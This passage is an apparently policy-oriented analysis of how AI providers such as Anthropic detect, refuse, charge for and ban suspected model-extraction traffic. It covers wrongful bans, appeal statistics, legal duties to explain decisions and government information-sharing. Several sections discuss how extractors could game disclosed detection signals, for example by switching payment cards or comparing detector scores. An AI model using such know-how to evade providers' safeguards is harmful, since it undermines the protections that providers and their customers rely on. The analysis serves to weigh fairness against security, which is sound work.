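The mildest result of a flag is a refusal. A developer who uses Anthropic's API gets an empty answer and a label for the policy area, such as "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of Claude's actions. If a reworded request still fails, it suggests contacting support.

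Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests flagged as reasoning extraction, so a wrongly flagged customer gets no answer until someone rewrites the prompt. In some other policy areas, a weaker model can answer the flagged request. A wrong flag there can affect more than one answer, because Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

Repeating a flagged request doesn't help. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's site, warn that the flagged text stays in the conversation and triggers another refusal. According to the June version of Anthropic's guide, blocked requests did not count towards a customer's rate limit, the cap on how much the customer can send in a given period. They now count, so a program that retries automatically can use up its owner's allowance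 without getting an answer.

Some defences cause problems for customers whom no classifier has flagged. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the limit on altering earlier messages also affects ordinary programs that shorten a long conversation or add a tool halfway through. Developers can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning and carry on, but this may use many more tokens. Anthropic first applied the limit only to new accounts, but it now covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

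A ban is much more serious, and an honest customer's risk of one depends partly on how many flags a provider allows. If errors are independent and affect 0.1 per cent of requests, a provider that bans accounts at the first flag would ban 63 per cent of honest customers who send 1,000 requests. Waiting for a third flag would reduce that to about 8 per cent. But waiting does little for people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. The unlucky customers in the clustered example, with one request in ten blocked, would reach a third flag after about 30 requests.

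When a provider bans accounts for their links to other accounts, a mistake about one account can lead to wrong bans on the accounts linked to it, and a single wrong decision can stop a whole company's work. The number of wrong decisions then understates the number of people affected.

### Charging for blocked requests

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude writes anything. In June, customers paid nothing for them. *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* still gives Anthropic's general rule that it charges only for successful calls. A refusal is technically a successful response with no content, so a customer who had read only that rule could be surprised by the bill.

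The charge covers refusals over biology, help with building competing AI models, and reasoning extraction. Refusals over cybersecurity and other harms remain free if they come before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and that it chose areas where it had measured few false positives. KultureGeek puts the limit at an error rate below 0.1 per cent and says the aim is to make repeated attempts expensive.

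The charge depends on the length of the request. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million input tokens, a blocked question of 400 tokens costs a fifth of a cent, while one that carries 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation costs $1. Short experiments would remain cheap for an extractor. Anthropic described a probing experiment of 12,000 requests, and a test of that size would cost $24 at 400 tokens per request, even if the filter blocked every one. The charge would matter more to a network that sends millions of long requests, but it would not deter one that uses stolen credentials, because the company they were stolen from would get the bill.

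KultureGeek objects that an innocent customer may find it hard to accept paying for the provider's mistake. The low false positive rate only partly answers this objection. In the example of 10 million requests, the rate is 0.1 per cent, but honest users sent 69 per cent of the blocked requests and would pay about that share of the charges if all requests were the same length. Precision better measures whether the charge falls on the right people, and a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision.

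Wrong flags probably cost most customers little. If the average blocked request in the example had 10,000 tokens, honest users would together pay about $500 a day at the invented price. But a customer with one badly worded template could pay far more than the average. Anthropic also earns money from these errors, which slightly weakens its incentive to correct them. It says the list of charged areas may change as it continues to measure errors. It could answer most of the objection by refunding charges when its staff confirm a mistake.

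Google has faced a similar complaint about safety filters in general. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, posted on Google's forum, a developer wrote that the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, blocked unsafe prompts without using any tokens. According to the post, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead receives a hidden safety instruction and writes its own refusal, and the customer pays for all of it, including the hidden instruction. If this one user's account is right, the customer pays more than under Anthropic's policy and gets no label showing that a filter was involved.

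### Mistaken and disputed bans

The best-documented wrongful ban affected Belo, a Latin American company that offers money transfers and prepaid cards. On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 of its Claude accounts. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that staff lost access to their conversation histories, their saved "skills" and Claude's connections to other software. Belo also had Gemini, but staff who switched to it would have had to leave that stored work behind. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained that the only way to appeal was a Google form.

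More than 15 hours after his complaint spread on X, Molina announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts and that the ban was apparently a false positive. Anthropic told him by email that it had investigated the appeal, and apologised for the inconvenience. Molina's remark that "Twitter is a service" suggests he thought his post had helped. If he was right, a firm with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

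NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes in full the notice Belo received. In it, Anthropic said its systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that broke its usage policy, and its team had reviewed them. That review evidently missed the mistake. The notice did not name the signals or the rule, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company suspected extraction. Sixty colleagues may well share a payment method, though, and Anthropic cited shared payment methods as one of the signs against DeepSeek.

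In October, Claude users with Russian passports reported bans that are harder to judge. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic asked him to prove his identity and suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his passport, two days after taking a subscription payment. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans. Another user could export his chats but not send new messages, and his appeal failed.

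Anthropic's published policy restricts the countries in which people may use Claude, but does not mention citizenship. The company has not commented on the complaints. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone caused the bans, and reports Anthropic's general explanation that it checks identities for security, safety and legal compliance. The timing suggests a link to nationality, but the several users comparing similar experiences online are not a random sample, because Russian passport holders who passed the check had little reason to post about it.

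One of the banned users in Georgia published a notice almost identical to Belo's, which also mentioned "signals" that staff had reviewed. Its authenticity is unconfirmed. If it is genuine, Anthropic sent nearly the same wording to a company it later cleared and to a person who had just shown a Russian passport, and neither could have told from the notice what to contest.

### What ban and appeal counts show

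Individual cases cannot show how common mistakes are. Anthropic publishes its total number of bans every six months, but does not separate bans for extraction from those for fraud, abuse or use from an unsupported country. It reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in its newest count (Anthropic, July 2026).

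| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose almost 25-fold. The faster rise in reversals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or banned a different mix of people. Anthropic's published description of the bans also changed from covering breaches of its usage policy in 2025 to including breaches of its terms of service and regional policy in 2026.

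The reversal rate of 0.37 per cent of all bans is closer to a minimum for the error rate than an estimate of it. The published counts are consistent with an error rate of either 1 or 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, there were 114,000 mistaken bans, and appeals corrected about 37 per cent of them. If 10 per cent were mistakes, there were 1.14 million, and appeals corrected less than 4 per cent.

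Only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. Many of the others probably belonged to fraudsters who opened new accounts, but wrongly banned customers might also give up, especially if they don't know what they are accused of. Those who do appeal can do little more than protest if they have been told only about "signals", whereas if they knew the accusation was extraction, they could send the code that produced the requests and explain what it was for. A reviewer who sees no new evidence will tend to confirm the original decision. A low reversal rate can therefore mean either that the bans were accurate or that the appeals had little chance of exposing the errors.

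The rate could also mislead in the other direction. If extraction networks appealed in bulk, for instance, they would lower the share of successful appeals even if Anthropic corrected every real mistake. To estimate the error rate, a provider would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

Readers can infer even less from OpenAI's published figures. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 government requests for user data other than content and 126,597 reports to a child protection hotline. The anonymous website No AI Lockout, which tracks account bans, says OpenAI has no single public table of bans and appeals comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's weekly count of accounts it acts against for distillation does not include the number of appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, a European filing, covers ChatGPT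 Search rather than the API that extractors usually want.

Online platforms in the European Union reverse contested decisions at nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate. They overturned about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). Most of the difference may come from what people were appealing. A user who contests the removal of a post knows which post it was, and a reviewer can read it.

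Account suspensions are harder to review on those platforms too. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms in Europe, reports that platforms do not supply the relevant content in the vast majority of suspension cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Without that content, even an outside reviewer cannot judge whether the platform was right.

### Who is most exposed

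People from countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude are vulnerable to wrong flags because evidence of where they are from is easy to mistake for evidence of where they are. A Russian who has moved to Georgia and a Russian in Moscow who uses a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere, may both connect from a Georgian address and show a Russian passport. Meduza reports that users who relied on VPNs in unsupported countries were also blocked in early October. It adds that some Chinese passport holders passed the identity check, which is evidence that Anthropic does not automatically ban everyone from an unsupported country.

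Huxiu's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026) describes a wave of bans at the end of June that hit almost all the Claude users its author knew of inside China, as well as one of his own two paid accounts. Those bans were probably correct under Anthropic's regional rules. They would be false positives only if Anthropic counted them as action against extraction, which is a reason to publish figures for regional bans and extraction bans separately.

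Many users reach Claude through a gateway, a server that passes on requests from many people. According to the same article, large Chinese companies run internal gateways because they cannot register an account for every employee. Companies elsewhere also use gateways for ordinary reasons, such as controlling costs. Suppose 200 honest employees each send 1,000 requests a month through one account. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, that account collects about 200 wrong flags a month, compared with one for a single employee's account. A provider that counts flags without allowing for volume could mistake the company for a persistent extractor.

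Customers of unofficial resellers face a greater risk of being wrongly flagged, because some other customers of the same reseller are extracting models. When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, someone who only wanted a translation also loses access. That person has usually broken Anthropic's access rules, knowingly or not, but has not copied anything.

Researchers who study AI models are exposed to wrong flags because their work involves asking a model to explain its reasoning, grade other models' answers and help with training code, often in bulk. Anthropic's suggested alternatives are also less useful to them than to most customers. A business analyst usually needs only a short explanation of an answer, but a researcher checking whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning needs to see that reasoning.

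When Anthropic made Fable 5's invisible safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users would see a notice "every time it happens". A researcher whose request is blocked now learns which policy area it involved and can rewrite the prompt or use another model. The notices sent to Belo and, apparently, to the user in Georgia gave less information about losing an account than the API gives about one blocked request.

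## What explanation a flagged user is owed

A statement of reasons is a provider's explanation to a user whose request or account it has restricted. The notice Belo received did not name the "signals" it cited, so the company had almost nothing to respond to.

Users need reasons partly so that they can contest mistakes. A laboratory accused of sharing a payment card with strangers can show that the other users are its doctoral students, but only if it knows the card was the problem. People who broke a rule without realising it also need to know which one, or they may break it again. Reasons given across many cases can also help to prove bias. The Claude users with Russian passports could compare little more than the timing of their bans. If each notice had named a rule, they could have checked whether Anthropic was accusing them all of the same thing.

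The usual reply is that extractors read the notices too. A provider can't explain itself only to honest users, because if it knew who they were, it would not have flagged them. If everyone it flags gets the same explanation, the audience depends on precision:

extractors informed per honest user informed = precision ÷ (1 − precision)

At a precision of 90 per cent, nine in ten of the flagged users who get an explanation are extractors. At 31 per cent, the figure in the earlier example of 10 million requests, about three in ten are. The objection to giving reasons is therefore stronger when the detector is more precise, and a provider that has not measured its detector's precision cannot know how strong the objection is.

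Extractors can also share what they learn, so one notice may inform a whole network. Belo's notice ended up in the press. When writing a standard notice, a provider should assume it will become public and consider how much it would help an extractor.

### When the fear of gaming is justified

Legal scholars call it gaming when people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. *The algorithm game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) treats gaming as a continuing contest. A designer who wants to know something hard to measure, such as whether a borrower will repay, relies on measurable features as proxies for it. People alter the proxies, and the designer responds with countermoves. The paper finds that the law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

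Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, examine when disclosure leads people to game an algorithm. They conclude that people can do this in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that blanket claims to the contrary are overblown. They judge the risk by how closely the algorithm's proxies are connected to what should decide the case, how easily people can alter those proxies, and whether the alterations lead to mistaken decisions.

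An extraction case should turn on whether the customer is training a forbidden model on the answers, but the provider cannot see this. The volume of requests is a fairly good proxy. If an extractor is told it was flagged for volume and sends far fewer requests, the provider may stop flagging it, but the extractor also gets far less to train on, so the mistake does little harm. A shared payment card is much more loosely connected to extraction. An extractor who changes cards can keep copying as before, so the provider makes a serious mistake if it then clears the account. The fear of gaming is therefore a much better reason for keeping signals like the card secret than for keeping volume secret.

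Cofone and Strandburg's general conclusion may be too optimistic for this subject. A loan applicant has one credit history and a strong interest in keeping it clean, whereas an extraction network can lose hundreds of accounts and learn something from each. Bambauer and Zarsky's countermoves are also a problem for honest users, because a laboratory might rewrite its software to satisfy a notice and then be flagged again when the provider switches to a different signal. But both problems come from precise disclosure, so neither is a good reason to hide which rule the provider thinks a customer has broken.

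### What the law requires

American law mostly leaves it to the contract to decide what explanation a flagged user is owed. No general federal statute requires a software company to explain why it closed a customer's account, and standard terms usually let a provider suspend anyone it believes has broken the rules. A customer can claim that the provider breached its own terms or acted in bad faith, but may have to sue or go to arbitration before seeing any evidence.

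American lenders have a stricter duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, at least on request, but it need not explain how its scoring system weighed them. The Act does not cover AI accounts, but because lenders face fraud too, it is a useful precedent for telling flagged users the type of evidence against them while keeping thresholds secret.

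The European Union's Digital Services Act contains the clearest general duty to give reasons. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user:

- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the rule it applied, and why
- the ways to seek redress

The explanation must be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances and give the user enough information to seek redress. A provider could probably withhold the threshold for flagging under that wording, but a notice that mentions only "signals" would probably not be enough. Online platforms must also let users complain internally for free for at least six months after a decision, and they cannot decide those complaints by automated means alone.

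Whether the Act covers model providers is less certain. A hosting service stores information at its users' request, and an online platform also spreads that information to the public. A chat application that keeps conversations and files is arguably a hosting service, but the case is weaker for an API that receives a prompt and returns an answer. Even if the Act applies, a provider must give reasons only when it objects to information that the user supplied. A provider could argue that it banned an extractor for a pattern of conduct and for how the extractor intended to use the answers. The user could reply that the provider objected to the prompts, which are information the user supplied.

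The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 is stricter but even less likely to apply. It requires a marketplace or app store to give a business specific facts when suspending it, and normally 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. The marketplace may withhold the facts if the law forbids disclosure or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. However, the regulation protects businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary. A firm that pays Anthropic for Claude's answers is just a customer, though a developer who sells an app through a chatbot's app directory might qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the regulation but keep the duty to give reasons during a transitional period.

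The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the widest reach, because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It protects individuals, so a university cannot use it, but a researcher can use Article 15 to request a copy of their personal data, including data connected with a ban. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. For those decisions, Article 15 also requires the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where Article 22 permits such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

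A provider may limit what it discloses to protect trade secrets or other people's data, but it may not refuse all disclosure on those grounds. A banned user would still have to show that losing an AI account was serious enough for Article 22 to apply. That is easier for a freelance programmer who needs the account to earn a living than for someone who used it to plan holidays.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would change Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Companies could then automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

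### The Uber and Ola rulings

The court cases closest to a ban for suspected model extraction involve drivers whom ride-hailing companies suspected of fraud. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts. It accused all four of fraud but described the alleged conduct to only one, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

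Uber said that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. A lower court accepted this in 2021 because the drivers had not disputed it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). But the appeal court found that, for three of the drivers, the review was little more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those drivers for their account.

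Uber also argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets, and that disclosing them would help people evade them and let competitors take advantage. The court accepted that trade secrets could limit disclosure but found that Uber had not justified withholding everything. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the judges thought disclosing only some of the information would protect the companies' secrets well enough. They ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data behind the bans, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully (WageIndicator, *Uber / Drivers*).

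The fourth driver, the one to whom Uber had described the alleged conduct, lost. Uber had also held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account, so the court found real human involvement plausible. Giving a reason and listening to the reply can therefore help the company as well as the user.

The other two cases concerned how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and scored drivers. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, one of the things the Ola drivers asked about was a "fraud probability score". The court granted most of the requests. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. An AI provider could do the same in one sentence, by telling a customer that it relied mainly on repetitive prompts and less on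 links between accounts.

In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the ruling the drivers had won, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with a complaint on behalf of French drivers. The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 without human assessment, and that the company had not told them enough about how the software worked. Uber has appealed and says its policies include human review, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

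Metikoš criticises the court's holding in the 2023 rulings that people have a right to an explanation of the logic only when a decision is fully automated. Under that holding, they lose the right if a person makes the final decision, even if the process is mostly automated. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Amsterdam court's interpretation, a provider that gives a reviewer real power over extraction bans may owe users less explanation, even though an algorithm still selects the users to review.

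### The trade-secret ruling of 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

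An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic, or at least by failing to explain properly why it could not. When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court-appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

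The Court ruled that a company cannot decide by itself that a trade secret outweighs a person's right to an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret, because the two interests must be weighed case by case.

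The ruling helps users banned for extraction on the question of secrecy, but the explanation it suggests is awkward for this kind of ban. Explaining how different data would have changed the result is very useful to someone refused a phone contract. But an extractor could learn from such an explanation how many fewer requests would have escaped detection. The Court offered it only as one possible form of explanation, so a provider could propose a safer one and show the threshold to the authority in confidence.

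The ruling does not guarantee banned AI users the same treatment. CK's case concerned a small monthly payment, which helps a user argue that losing a paid AI account is significant, but the Court did not decide how serious an effect must be. A provider could also try to avoid the question by showing that a person with real authority made the decision.

### Four explanations for one banned laboratory

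Suppose a university laboratory studies how AI models grade student essays. Over three weeks it sends 80,000 requests from four accounts that share a university payment card. Every request uses the same template and asks for a grade with an explanation. The provider suspects extraction and bans all four accounts, although the laboratory has no plan to train a model. The table compares four notices the provider could send.

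| Explanation | What the laboratory gains | What an extractor would gain |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | It knows only that it has lost access, and may spend its appeal on the wrong issue | It learns that the provider caught it, and when |
| The rule: training another model on the answers | It can send its research plan and code and show what it did with the answers | Very little, because it knows what it was doing |
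| The type of evidence: repetitive bulk requests from linked accounts | It can explain the template and the shared card, and correct a false link | It learns which kind of signal gave it away |
| The full evidence: logs, account links, scores and thresholds | It can check every fact and calculation | It learns the limits of the detector, and perhaps other customers' data |

Telling the laboratory which rule it was banned under helps it a great deal and does the provider almost no harm. Without that information, the laboratory might assume that the problem was an unpaid bill or a colleague's foreign address. Once the provider has revealed the ban, there seems to be no security reason to withhold the rule.

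Whether to name the type of evidence is a closer decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published broad descriptions of the patterns they look for, so a notice that repeats one mainly confirms that the pattern mattered in the user's case. An extractor could still compare notices across many accounts. The provider can limit what the extractor learns by choosing from a short, fixed list of descriptions and sending the same one to every account it bans as part of a network.

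Some of the full evidence is safer to share than the rest. The provider could tell the laboratory which of its accounts showed suspicious activity and on what dates. If nobody at the laboratory was running its software on those dates, it may discover that someone has stolen its credentials. The score is much riskier to share, because an extractor that sees its score fall from 85 to 81 after a change knows that the change helped, even if the provider never reveals the threshold.

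In most cases, the best notice would therefore name the rule, the type of evidence, the accounts and the dates. During a live investigation, the provider might name only the rule at first and set a date for giving the rest. If it still withheld details after that date, it should at least say so and explain why, as the Austrian court expected of Dun & Bradstreet.

### Remedies that reveal little

A provider can correct some mistakes without revealing more evidence. The simplest way is human review by someone who can change the result. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued in its 2025 draft guidance that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. Reviewers also need evidence beyond whatever triggered the flag, and review alone was not enough for Belo.

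A reviewer can get new evidence by asking the user questions. If the provider asks everyone who appeals what their project is, who pays for the accounts and what they do with the model's answers, users can't tell from the questions which signal got them flagged. The laboratory could answer all of them in an afternoon. An extractor could lie, but it would have to invent a project that fitted the provider's records without seeing them.

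For serious cases, a second reviewer who had no part in the ban could examine the whole file. Suppose that each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the wrongful bans they examine. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent get past both:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the second reviewer relies on the same misleading signals and makes the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore see the user's answers as well as the provider's file.

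That reviewer could also work outside the company. Data protection authorities, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy, can demand information from companies. Another model is the EU's trade secrets directive, which lets courts in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets restrict sensitive documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. This would be risky if the person on the other side might be an extractor. British courts avoid a similar risk in some national security cases by showing the secret material to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded person but generally cannot discuss the material with them. Such a lawyer could spot a weak inference in the file on the laboratory, but could not freely ask the laboratory about it, so the laboratory would still need a basic account of the accusation.

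The staff time needed for review looks manageable for a large provider. If Anthropic's staff spent 30 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals it received in the first half of 2026, the work would take 199,000 hours, or about 220 full-time reviewers working 900 hours each over the six months. Anthropic could manage with fewer by quickly rejecting obvious fraud and saving the second review for customers who would lose the most.

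Proof of identity can settle some cases without any discussion of signals. A university can confirm that the four accounts belong to one laboratory, which explains the shared card, but not what the researchers will do with the answers. Academics sometimes distil models too, so the provider also needs proof of purpose, such as a research plan or an ethics committee's approval. Both checks favour established institutions over independent researchers, who may have no one to vouch for them. Users also have to hand over sensitive documents, and the Russian passport holders who lost access after doing so have good reason to distrust the process.

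If doubt remains, the provider can restore access under limits. With a cap of 2,000 requests a day, the laboratory could repeat its study in 40 days instead of three weeks, which is inconvenient but much better than a permanent ban. The cap should apply to the whole verified institution, because a network that recovered 1,000 accounts with separate caps could still send 2 million requests a day. It should also be the same for every restored customer and unrelated to the detection threshold, so that it reveals nothing about how the provider detects extraction. The provider could offer this limited access as soon as customers prove who they are, so that honest laboratories can keep working while they wait for a decision.

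## Why governments and companies share details in confidence

A ban protects only the provider that imposes it, because an extractor who loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. OpenAI has argued that stronger defences at one company achieve little if extractors can move to the least protected provider. AI companies therefore have good reason to warn each other, and the US government has offered to help. Most of these warnings are confidential, so a customer could lose several services because of a report they have never seen.

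### What companies tell each other

No single company sees the whole of a large campaign. In an example from CNAS, an extractor queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, so each company sees only part of the traffic. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little or nothing. Amazon can see the traffic but has less reason to look for extraction, because its business doesn't depend on Claude staying ahead of other models.

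The information that could fill these gaps varies a good deal in how sensitive it is:

- Technical indicators show how a campaign works. Examples are a repeated prompt template or a method of drawing out hidden reasoning.
- Account and network data include email addresses, payment details and internet addresses.
- Attributions name the organisation that a company believes is behind a campaign.

A description of an extraction technique does not identify any customer, and other providers can test the technique on their own models. Payment details are better for recognising a banned network when it opens accounts elsewhere, but they may belong to an innocent firm whose credentials were stolen. Knowing who was responsible does little to help a company block traffic, and the company cannot easily check the attribution without the evidence.

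Sharing can also multiply mistakes. Suppose 100,000 honest customers each use two providers, and each provider wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If the providers decide separately and their errors are independent, about 10 customers lose both services:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

If each provider bans everyone the other reports, 1,990 customers lose access to both services. Each provider might also take the other's ban as confirmation of its own, although only one of them had evidence. A provider can avoid most of this harm by examining an account when it receives a shared warning, and banning the account only on evidence from its own service.

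### The channels and their limits

Companies share details mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that members shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange. The article argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government says so. Its author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity.

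There is a good case for that statement, but antitrust law also protects customers. Competitors that agree on whom to refuse can shut a business out of a whole market, and a start-up building a rival model is an obvious target. The government could let companies share techniques and signs of fraudulent accounts without letting them agree on bans.

Federal agencies are a second channel. The joint advisory of 8 September covers how to detect distillation, the tactics extractors use and ways to reduce the damage, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water companies, is marked TLP:CLEAR. This label is part of the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may pass information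 on, from TLP:RED, which restricts it to the individuals who receive it, to TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone publish it. The agencies evidently thought they could describe extraction methods publicly without helping extractors too much, which weakens the case for companies to keep the same general descriptions secret.

Companies also write to Congress, as OpenAI did in February. A letter to a committee can prompt hearings or legislation, but the committee decides whether the public sees it, and lawmakers hear first from companies that would benefit from action against their competitors.

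### The American position at the end of 2026

On 23 April, the White House set out its policy in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum commits the administration to tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls for specific accountability mechanisms to be added.

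Kratsios named no companies in the memorandum (Defense One, 2026). A day later, the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The public learned the names from press reports on the cable, including TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The administration was therefore confident enough to accuse the three firms to foreign governments, but did not name them in its published policy.

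In June President Trump signed a further memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. By September the government was naming companies in public. The joint advisory accuses six firms of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. It also claims that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

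The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. According to Just Security, the bill would require the executive branch to identify, within 180 days, the foreign entities that had carried out extraction attacks and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years. Companies could send the government information in confidence, but the government would publish a list of attackers. The bill would also require officials to consider trade restrictions on each attacker and allow the president to freeze its assets.

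Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, meets in January. Its supporters could add it to the year-end defence bill, but even then the first report would not be due until about the middle of 2027. Two House members introduced a more modest proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

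The strongest measure officials have considered so far is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. To add a company, a committee of officials from several departments needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests, a standard quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The committee can rely on classified evidence that the company never sees.

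*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Whether a company is blacklisted can therefore depend as much on diplomacy as on evidence, so a company's absence from the list does not mean that officials cleared it.

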